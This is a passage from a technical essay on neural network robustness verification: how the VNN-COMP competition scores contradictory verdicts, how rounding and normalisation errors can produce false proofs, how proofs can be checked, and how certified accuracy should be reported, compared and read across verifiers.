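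König also compared the verifiers at equal rental cost by cutting the GPU programs' limit to about 77 seconds. With this shorter limit, αβ-CROWN decided only 2 fewer MNIST queries and 9 fewer CIFAR-10 queries, while BaDNB decided 17 and 115 fewer. The proof counts in the table probably also use this limit, because they come from a joint comparison of CPU and GPU programs.

Running several verifiers can settle some queries that a single verifier leaves undecided. On the MNIST networks, VeriNet and nnenum together decided 1,817 queries with half an hour each, while VeriNet alone decided 1,799 with a full hour. This small gain required no extra CPU time.

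When König applied the same analysis to the results of the 2022 verification competition, the GPU programs no longer complemented each other much. In all three categories, MN-BaB and VeriNet decided no problems that the other GPU programs did not. Marabou, a CPU program, still decided 36 convolutional and residual-network problems that no other program could, although αβ-CROWN decided far more in total. The competition had only 17 networks for image robustness. Its participants also adapt their software to the benchmarks, so the results are better evidence of what a well-tuned program can do than of what a new user would get from it.

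### How the competition handles contradictory verdicts

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition has run every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen programs in the latest round. αβ-CROWN came first, as it did in 2025.

A program gets 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong result, and gets nothing for a timeout, an error or "unknown". The organisers then rescale the points on each benchmark so that the best program gets 100. A high rank doesn't necessarily mean a high certified accuracy, because counterexamples earn as many points as proofs.

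The time limits also differ from those in training papers. The limits on one benchmark may total at most six hours, enough for 100 images at 3.6 minutes each. Six hours spread over the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would allow about two seconds per image.

The penalty discourages guessing, but not completely. If a verdict has probability p of being wrong, and the organisers detect every error, submitting it pays on average when

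$$10(1-p) - 150p > 0, \qquad \text{that is, when } p < \tfrac{1}{16}.$$

A program could thus gain points even if 6% of its verdicts were wrong. An error rate that high would remove the guarantee from a certified accuracy.

The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so when two programs disagree, the one that reports a violation has to provide a valid counterexample. If it doesn't, the "robust" verdict stands. A program therefore loses points for a false proof only if another program finds a counterexample, so false proofs are hardest to catch on the images where counterexamples are hardest to find.

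König's study has the same weakness. Some of its verifiers return no counterexample by default, so König counted queries with conflicting results as robust. That is reasonable for comparing how many problems each program solves, but a certified accuracy calculated this way could include false proofs.

Verifiers sometimes return wrong verdicts. König excluded CGDTest, an incomplete verifier, from the reanalysis of the 2022 competition partly because it had produced a substantial number of incorrect results. A verdict can also be correct without being a proof. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes several methods used by NNV that year, one of which gave only probabilistic guarantees.

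Until 2026, two contradictory verdicts could both be correct under the rules. Because computers round numbers, the organisers accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small tolerance. The two-neuron network used earlier, with c = 2.0001 and inputs between −1 and 1, has a smallest margin of 0.0001, so it is robust. But with a tolerance of 0.001, a program could submit x₁ = 1.001 and x₂ = 0, where the margin is −0.0019. That program would have refuted a slightly different property from the one another program had proved.

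Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample has to lie inside the original set of allowed inputs, with no tolerance. The organisers run the network on it in a fixed software environment and check the output. If the output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the program that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but the counterexample doesn't count against programs that reported "robust". So two contradictory verdicts can still both earn points, although the organisers now label such cases separately.

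Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise. Their reference program also rounds its results, so a counterexample very close to the boundary may be valid on one computer but not on another.

### How a false proof can arise

The theorems about sound verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but most verifiers calculate with rounded numbers. Single precision, the usual 32-bit format, keeps 24 binary digits, so one operation can be wrong by about 6 parts in 100 million. In CNN7's fully connected layer for CIFAR-10, each neuron adds up 32,768 products. If every rounding error had the same sign, the total error could reach about 0.2% of the sum of the products' absolute values, but in practice most of the errors cancel.

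Such an error matters only if the bound is close to zero. But branch and bound stops splitting a subcase as soon as its bound becomes positive, so a proof can contain many bounds that are barely positive. Even in a proof with 200,000 final subcases, a single one whose true bound is negative leaves part of the allowed set without a proof.

A verifier can keep rounding from creating a false proof by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, which makes the bounds slightly looser. According to the descriptions in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT maintains floating-point soundness, and αβ-CROWN runs with either 32-bit or 64-bit numbers. Using 64 bits makes rounding errors much smaller, but it doesn't by itself guarantee that they are in the safe direction.

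A proof can also be correct for the network on paper and wrong for the program that runs it. Suppose a network has the margin

$$m = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 16{,}777{,}216) - 16{,}777{,}216 - 0.25,$$

where x lies between 0.5 and 1. In exact arithmetic, the margin equals x − 0.25, which is at least 0.25, so the network is robust. In single precision, neighbouring numbers just above 16,777,216 are 2 apart, so adding x has no effect. If the program works from left to right, the margin is −0.25 for every allowed input. In 64-bit arithmetic, the same weights give the correct sign.

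Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network, but the example shows that a sound verifier that assumes exact arithmetic proves robustness only for the mathematical function. The user relies on a program that computes this function, and its results can change with the number format and the order of the additions.

Batch normalisation can cause larger differences, because each batch normalisation layer uses a mean and a variance after training, in addition to the trained weights. Kaulen and colleagues note that De Palma and colleagues compute these from both clean and perturbed images, while Mao and colleagues use statistics over the whole population. Changing the statistics changes the network's function even if every trained weight stays the same, so a re-verification has to keep the statistics fixed too.

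The verifier may also be given the wrong ε. Image classifiers often normalise their inputs by dividing each colour value by a standard deviation. Dividing by 0.25 makes the range of values four times as wide, so ε must also be four times as large. If ε isn't rescaled, the verifier will prove robustness only for changes up to a quarter of the intended size. Each proof is valid for that smaller radius, but the certified accuracy reported for the intended radius can be far too high.

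File formats can cause similar mix-ups. According to Ladner and colleagues, the competition's first format for properties, VNN-LIB 1.0, had no well-defined syntax, and each team wrote its own program to read it. The verifiers therefore accepted subtly different versions of the language. The 2026 competition introduced version 2.0, which has a formal grammar and shared software for reading it.

### Checking the proofs

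The quickest check for false proofs is to compare certified accuracy with adversarial accuracy. If certified accuracy is higher, at least one proof is false, or the verifier and the attack tested different networks or allowed different changes to the images. This check can still miss many false proofs. On Mao and colleagues' MTL-IBP network at 2/255, 3.28% of images were undecided, so a faulty verifier could have added up to 328 false proofs without raising certified accuracy above adversarial accuracy.

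Comparing results image by image is better than comparing totals, which can hide a contradiction. But the attack has to run on the images that the verifier certified. If a pipeline attacks every image first and sends the verifier only those that withstand the attack, certified accuracy can never exceed accuracy under that attack, however many false proofs the verifier produces. A new, stronger attack on the certified images could reveal those false proofs.

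A second verifier helps most if it shares little code with the first. Kaulen and colleagues' training software gets its bounds from the auto_LiRPA library, which αβ-CROWN also uses. An error in auto_LiRPA could produce the same false proof during both the search and the final verification. Agreement with a program based on different methods, such as a mixed-integer solver, would be stronger evidence that a proof is correct.

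Attacks and second verifiers check the final verdict for errors. ACT, an entry in the 2026 competition, can also detect errors in the intermediate bounds. It runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the intermediate values lie within the verifier's bounds. In the two-neuron example, the input of neuron 1 ranges from −2 to 2. If a faulty verifier gave the interval as [−1, 1], the sample x₁ = x₂ = 0.9 would produce 1.8 and reveal the mistake. This check works even when the image is robust and so has no counterexample. However, it may miss a bound that is only slightly too tight, because random samples seldom come close to the extreme values.

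Developers can also test a verifier on problems with planted counterexamples, where they know the input is not robust. Any "robust" verdict is then an error, and the share of such verdicts is the verifier's rate of false proofs on that benchmark. The counterexamples have to be hard for attacks to find, because most complete verifiers search for a counterexample before attempting a proof. If that search finds the planted one, the verifier never runs the code that produces proofs. A low error rate on such a benchmark also may not carry over to ordinary trained networks.

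The most direct check would be a proof certificate, a record that a separate program can use to confirm the result. For branch and bound, it could list the splits and the slopes and multipliers used to compute the bound in each leaf. In the two-neuron example with c = 2.5, the program would confirm that the three leaves cover every case and that the bound in each is positive.

The checker can be much simpler than the verifier because it doesn't have to search. The verifier can use any method to find the slopes and multipliers, and can round them, as long as they stay within their allowed ranges and the checker recalculates the hidden intervals and the final bound with exact or safely rounded arithmetic.

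Certificates can be very large because they have to cover every leaf of the search tree, and β-CROWN's searches on the Base network averaged hundreds of thousands of subcases. For a whole test set, it may be more practical to check a random sample of the proofs. If 300 sampled proofs all pass, the share of false proofs is below about 1% with 95% confidence. For a certified accuracy of 64%, that would limit the error to about 0.6 percentage points. The sample has to be drawn from all the proofs, including the longest, because false proofs may be most likely where the search created the most leaves.

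## How to report and read a certified accuracy

A single pass over the test set can produce nearly all the numbers a reader needs to judge a certified accuracy. It should start with the methods that need the least computation and pass on only the images that are still undecided:

1. Classify the unaltered images. A misclassified image can't count as robust, so it needs no further work.
2. Attack the correctly classified images and save every counterexample.
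3. Compute box bounds for the images that withstood the attack.
4. Compute linear bounds for the images that box bounds did not certify.
5. Run branch and bound on the rest, up to a time limit per image.

Attacking first doesn't lower certified accuracy, because no sound verifier could have certified the images that the attack removes. For the same reason, the count from step 3 is the box-certified accuracy of the whole test set. Step 4 gives the result for the better of box and linear bounds. To measure linear bounds alone, a researcher has to run them on every image that withstood the attack.

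Branch and bound can also find counterexamples, and these should lower the adversarial accuracy. Mao and colleagues combined PGD with the attack built into MN-BaB and found the combination slightly stronger than AutoAttack on their certified-training networks.

Researchers should then run a new attack on the certified images to look for false proofs. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) found such errors by testing verifiers on problems with known answers.

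### A sample report

Network X is imaginary, as are all its figures. It classifies CIFAR-10 images, and the perturbation radius is 2/255.

| Stage | Images in | Proved robust | Shown not robust | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 10,000 | – | 2,200 | 7,800 |
| Attack | 7,800 | – | 1,150 | 6,650 |
| Box bounds | 6,650 | 1,800 | – | 4,850 |
| Linear bounds | 4,850 | 3,000 | – | 1,850 |
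| Branch and bound | 1,850 | 1,450 | 150 | 250 |

These counts supply the percentages in the report, which also has to describe the conditions of the run.

| Item | Entry for network X |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 78.00% |
| Certified accuracy, box bounds | 18.00% |
| Certified accuracy, better of box and linear bounds | 48.00% |
| Certified accuracy, with branch and bound | 62.50% |
| Adversarial accuracy | 65.00%, from PGD and branch and bound |
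| Undecided share | 2.50% (230 timeouts, 20 memory errors) |
| Test inputs | all 10,000 test images, none used for tuning |
| Allowed changes | 2/255 per colour value, before normalisation |
| Verifier | name and version, default settings, 64-bit numbers, batch size 512 |
| Time limit | 300 seconds of wall-clock time per image for branch and bound |
| Hardware | one graphics processor with 24 GB of memory |
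| Total time | 28 hours for branch and bound |
| Files | weights, batch normalisation statistics, and the result for each image |

Clean and adversarial accuracy together show that at least 13% of the images are correctly classified but not robust, so no verifier can certify them.

True robust accuracy lies between the strong certified accuracy, 62.50%, and the adversarial accuracy, 65.00%. A better verifier could therefore raise the certified accuracy by at most 2.50 points. If network X had the same certified accuracy but an adversarial accuracy of 75%, its true robust accuracy would be much less certain.

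The verifier gap is the difference between the strong result and the box result, which is 44.50 points here. The low box result therefore doesn't mean that the network is fragile, but anyone who can run only box bounds can prove robustness for just 18% of the images. Linear bounds raise this to 48%, and the remaining 14.50 points require branch and bound.

The cause of each undecided result matters because more time might settle some of the 230 timeouts, while the 20 memory errors need different hardware or settings. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* also proposes describing each problem by properties such as its share of unstable neurons, to help explain timeouts. This share alone isn't enough to explain them, since it had little effect on timeouts for some kinds of problem.

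A time limit is hard to interpret without knowing the hardware. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues allowed 1,000 seconds per image on an Nvidia L4, while Kaulen and colleagues allowed the same time on a much faster H100. The report should also say what the limit covers. Kaulen and colleagues counted all wall-clock time, whereas the 45-second limit in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* applied only to branch and bound.

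### Which images belong in the percentage

Network X's 6,250 certified images make up 62.50% of the test set but 80.13% of the correctly classified images. König and colleagues note that the image sets in the 2022 verification competition excluded misclassified images, so a percentage calculated from those sets corresponds to the 80.13% figure.

A certified accuracy has to count undecided images as not certified. Otherwise, a shorter time limit could raise the result by removing difficult images from the total. Leaving out the 250 undecided images, for example, would raise the result from 62.50% to 64.10%. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* excluded timeouts from its robustness statistics, which was reasonable because it wanted to compare two methods on the same decided cases, and it published the timeout rates.

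Filtering the images can change the percentage even more. The 2026 competition included a benchmark of two vision transformers, a different architecture from CNN7. According to Ladner and colleagues, its designers removed the images that a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts could break and those that a CROWN-like verifier easily certified. They then kept 100 random images per network.

A similar filter applied to network X would leave the 1,850 images that reach branch and bound. Branch and bound would prove 78.38% of them robust, while linear bounds would prove none. Such a filter is useful for comparing verifiers because it removes the images on which most of them agree. Because those images are missing, the results don't describe the network's robustness on ordinary test images.

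### Rules in existing benchmarks and standards

In 2024, König and colleagues wrote that neural network verification had no commonly agreed evaluation protocols yet. The competition's rules cover part of what researchers need to report with a certified accuracy. They define each problem by its network, property and time limit, and all programs run on rented machines of equal cost. The organisers also use tiny networks to measure each program's startup time, and correct the time limit for it. In 2026 they released their evaluation software, so other researchers can run the same process on their own machines.

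The competition ranks verifiers, however, so its score counts solved problems and does not include the networks' clean accuracy. A researcher who followed its rules would still have to report the accuracies listed in the sample report.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) is an international standard on how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving robustness. Its draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2022), lists three possible results of an analysis: a proof, a counterexample, or an inconclusive result. The sample report separates these results, so readers are less likely to mistake a failed proof for evidence of fragility.

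### Ranking networks verified in different ways

Two networks can be ranked even if their certified accuracies come from different verifiers. Network A is more robust than network B on a test set if A's certified accuracy is higher than B's adversarial accuracy:

$$\mathrm{True}(A) \ge \mathrm{Cert}(A) > \mathrm{Adv}(B) \ge \mathrm{True}(B).$$

The test images and the allowed changes must be the same for both networks. A can be verified with any sound verifier and any time limit, and B needs only an attack. This makes the rule useful for older methods, because if the weights are available, a researcher can attack the old network instead of spending days verifying it again.

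The rule settles 12 of the 15 comparisons among the six certified-training networks in Mao and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. MTL-IBP's certified accuracy of 64.41% is above the adversarial accuracies of IBP (56.10%), CROWN-IBP (57.28%) and TAPS (62.62%), but below those of SABR (65.56%) and STAPS (66.09%). SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP can't be ranked against one another, but all three are more robust than TAPS, which is more robust than CROWN-IBP, which is more robust than IBP.

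At 8/255, the rule ranks CROWN-IBP below each of the other five networks, which are too close together to rank against each other. The PGD-trained network can't be ranked against any of these six at either radius, because its certified accuracy is about zero and its adversarial accuracy is higher than any of their certified accuracies.

The same four numbers also limit the size of A's lead:

$$\mathrm{Cert}(A)-\mathrm{Adv}(B) \;\le\; \mathrm{True}(A)-\mathrm{True}(B) \;\le\; \mathrm{Adv}(A)-\mathrm{Cert}(B).$$

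At 2/255, the CROWN-IBP network's certified accuracy is between 1.01 and 1.29 points higher than the IBP network's. This difference is enough to rank the two trained networks, but it is weak evidence about which training method is better, because certified accuracy varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points for each method.

If the rule doesn't settle a comparison, more verification time for A or a stronger attack on B may help. Comparing the two certified accuracies directly is safe only if the verifier and its budget were the same. Even then, the comparison shows which network that verifier can certify on more inputs, which may not be the network that is truly more robust.

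### Sampling error and paired counts

For a given test set, a certified accuracy is an exact count. It becomes an estimate when a reader uses it to predict results on new images of the same kind. If the test images are a random sample of N images and the certified accuracy is p, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

The table gives the error in percentage points for a certified accuracy of 60%.

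| Images | Standard error | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 59 to 61 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 57 to 63 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 53 to 67 |

With 200 images, differences of a few points between separately tested networks could easily be due to the choice of images. A paper that verifies only part of the test set should explain how the images were chosen. The first 200 images in a file are easy for others to check but aren't a random sample, so the formula may not apply.

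When two verifiers run on the same network and images, the separate errors are misleading. Suppose verifier W certifies 120 of 200 images and verifier S certifies 128. If these were independent samples, the lead of 4 points would have a standard error of 4.9 points, too large to conclude anything. But most images are easy or hard for both verifiers, and only those on which they disagree affect the lead. If b is the number that only S proves and c the number that only W proves, the lead is (b − c)/N and its standard error is

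$$\frac{\sqrt{\,b+c-(b-c)^2/N\,}}{N}.$$

If S proves every image that W proves and eight more, the standard error of the lead is 1.4 points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance in the sample. If S alone proves 28 images and W alone proves 20, the lead is the same but its standard error is 3.5 points. Both cases give the same totals, 120 and 128, so papers that compare verifiers should report b and c.

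Paired counts also help compare two networks on the same images. Mao and colleagues counted how many of their six certified-training networks were certified on each MNIST image at ε = 0.3. All six were certified on 9,180 images, and none were certified on 452. If the networks had failed independently, the expected counts would have been 6,816 and 0.

Comparing training methods adds another source of error, because each random seed produces a different network. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) concludes that this variation substantially reduces confidence in certified robustness claims. Mao and colleagues and Kaulen and colleagues measured much smaller standard deviations, at most about 0.7 points on CIFAR-10, but these are still larger than many published leads of one method over another. Testing on more images doesn't reduce this error, so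 a claim about a training method needs several trained networks.

### Tuning on the test set

The sampling formula also assumes that nobody used the test images to choose the network. In certified training, researchers commonly try many settings and keep the networks that do best on the test set. Some of these networks do well partly because they happen to suit those images.

If 300 equally robust networks were each tested with an independent sampling error of 0.5 points, the highest-scoring one would on average appear about 1.4 points better than it is. In practice, the networks are tested on the same images and fail on many of the same ones, so their errors are not independent and this bias should be smaller.

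Kaulen and colleagues first tuned on the test set to make their results comparable with earlier work, although they call the practice "clearly problematic". They then repeated the search for CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning, and measured the selected networks on the test set. The Pareto fronts were worse than in the first search for all four training methods at 2/255, and almost everywhere at 8/255. They conclude that earlier results substantially overestimate performance on new images.

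Part of the difference may come from training on fewer images. If the networks in the second search learned from only the remaining four fifths of the training images, they would probably have been somewhat worse even without any bias in the selection. Retraining with the chosen settings on all the training images would remove this disadvantage. De Palma and colleagues did this when they compared ways of choosing α.

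Tuning can also favour a lucky seed. Kaulen and colleagues trained each setting once during the search, then retrained the selected ones with three seeds. Some of these had lower average clean and certified accuracy than another selected setting, so they no longer belonged on the Pareto front.

Tuning on the test set leaves every proof valid and the count of certified images in that set correct. But it biases predictions for new images and comparisons between methods, especially if one method had more settings to try. The remedy is to choose everything, including the training settings, the seed and the verifier's options, on separate validation images, and then verify the test images once.

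### Which verifier should count

Researchers disagree about how much effort to put into verification. Mao et al. and De Palma et al. used branch and bound for their main results. The argument for this is that every sound certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, so the highest one is closest to the true value. Box bounds can make a robust network look fragile and can reverse the ranking of networks.

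Kaulen and colleagues prefer networks that are quick to verify because large computing requirements could restrict this research to a few well-equipped groups. They also found that much shorter time limits were enough to distinguish the networks in their experiments.

The second reason supports shorter searches but not replacing branch and bound with CROWN, because CROWN's ranking of their MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 agreed only weakly with αβ-CROWN's. Kaulen and colleagues also recommend long time limits for published results. So the two groups largely agree on how to measure a finished network and disagree mainly about what training should aim for.

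Training for easy verification can reduce accuracy and robustness. Mao and colleagues' IBP network at 2/255 is easy to certify with box bounds, but it is worse on both measures than their MTL-IBP network. Training for CROWN instead of box bounds may sacrifice less, because Kaulen and colleagues' retrained MTL-IBP network came within 3.12 points of their IBP network under CROWN and had a much higher clean accuracy.

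Maleki and Adibi warn that a mismatch between the bound used in training and the verifier used later can by itself lower certified accuracy. A report of certified accuracy should therefore also state which bound the training loss used.

I think the choice of verifier should depend on how people will use the proofs. An assessment before release verifies a test set once to estimate true robust accuracy, so it should use the strongest verifier available, and a few days of computing may be acceptable. The resulting percentage doesn't certify any image that arrives later, though.

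A system that certifies every input while in use needs a new proof each time, often within a fraction of a second. On Kaulen and colleagues' MTL-IBP networks at 2/255, αβ-CROWN took an average of 47 seconds per image. A camera that records ten images a second leaves 0.1 seconds for each. Box bounds could fit into that time, since they take about as much computation as classifying the image twice. If network X ran in such a system, its relevant certified accuracy would be the 18.00% from box bounds rather than the 62.50% from branch and bound, which would take too long to run.

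For this use, Mao and colleagues' IBP network would be the better choice if proofs matter most, because box bounds certify almost nothing for their MTL-IBP network. The system would also need a way to handle inputs without a proof, such as sending them to a person or a slower verifier.

In deployment, the correct class is unknown, so the verifier can prove only that the predicted class stays the same over the allowed changes. An image can pass this check even if the network misclassifies it.

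The image may also have been altered before the verifier receives it. If the alteration was at most ε, a proof at radius ε around the received image covers the original and shows that both get the same class. But that proof has to cover images as far as 2ε from the original, so the verifier may fail on the received image even if it succeeds at radius ε around the original. An attacker might therefore be able to prevent a proof without being able to change the predicted class.

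Box bounds offer a simple way to test whether an input can still be certified after it has been altered. They never get looser when the input region shrinks to a subset of itself, so a box proof at radius 2ε around the original input guarantees a box proof at radius ε around every version altered by at most ε. Anyone reporting on a system that relies on box bounds in deployment should therefore give its box-certified accuracy at both ε and 2ε.
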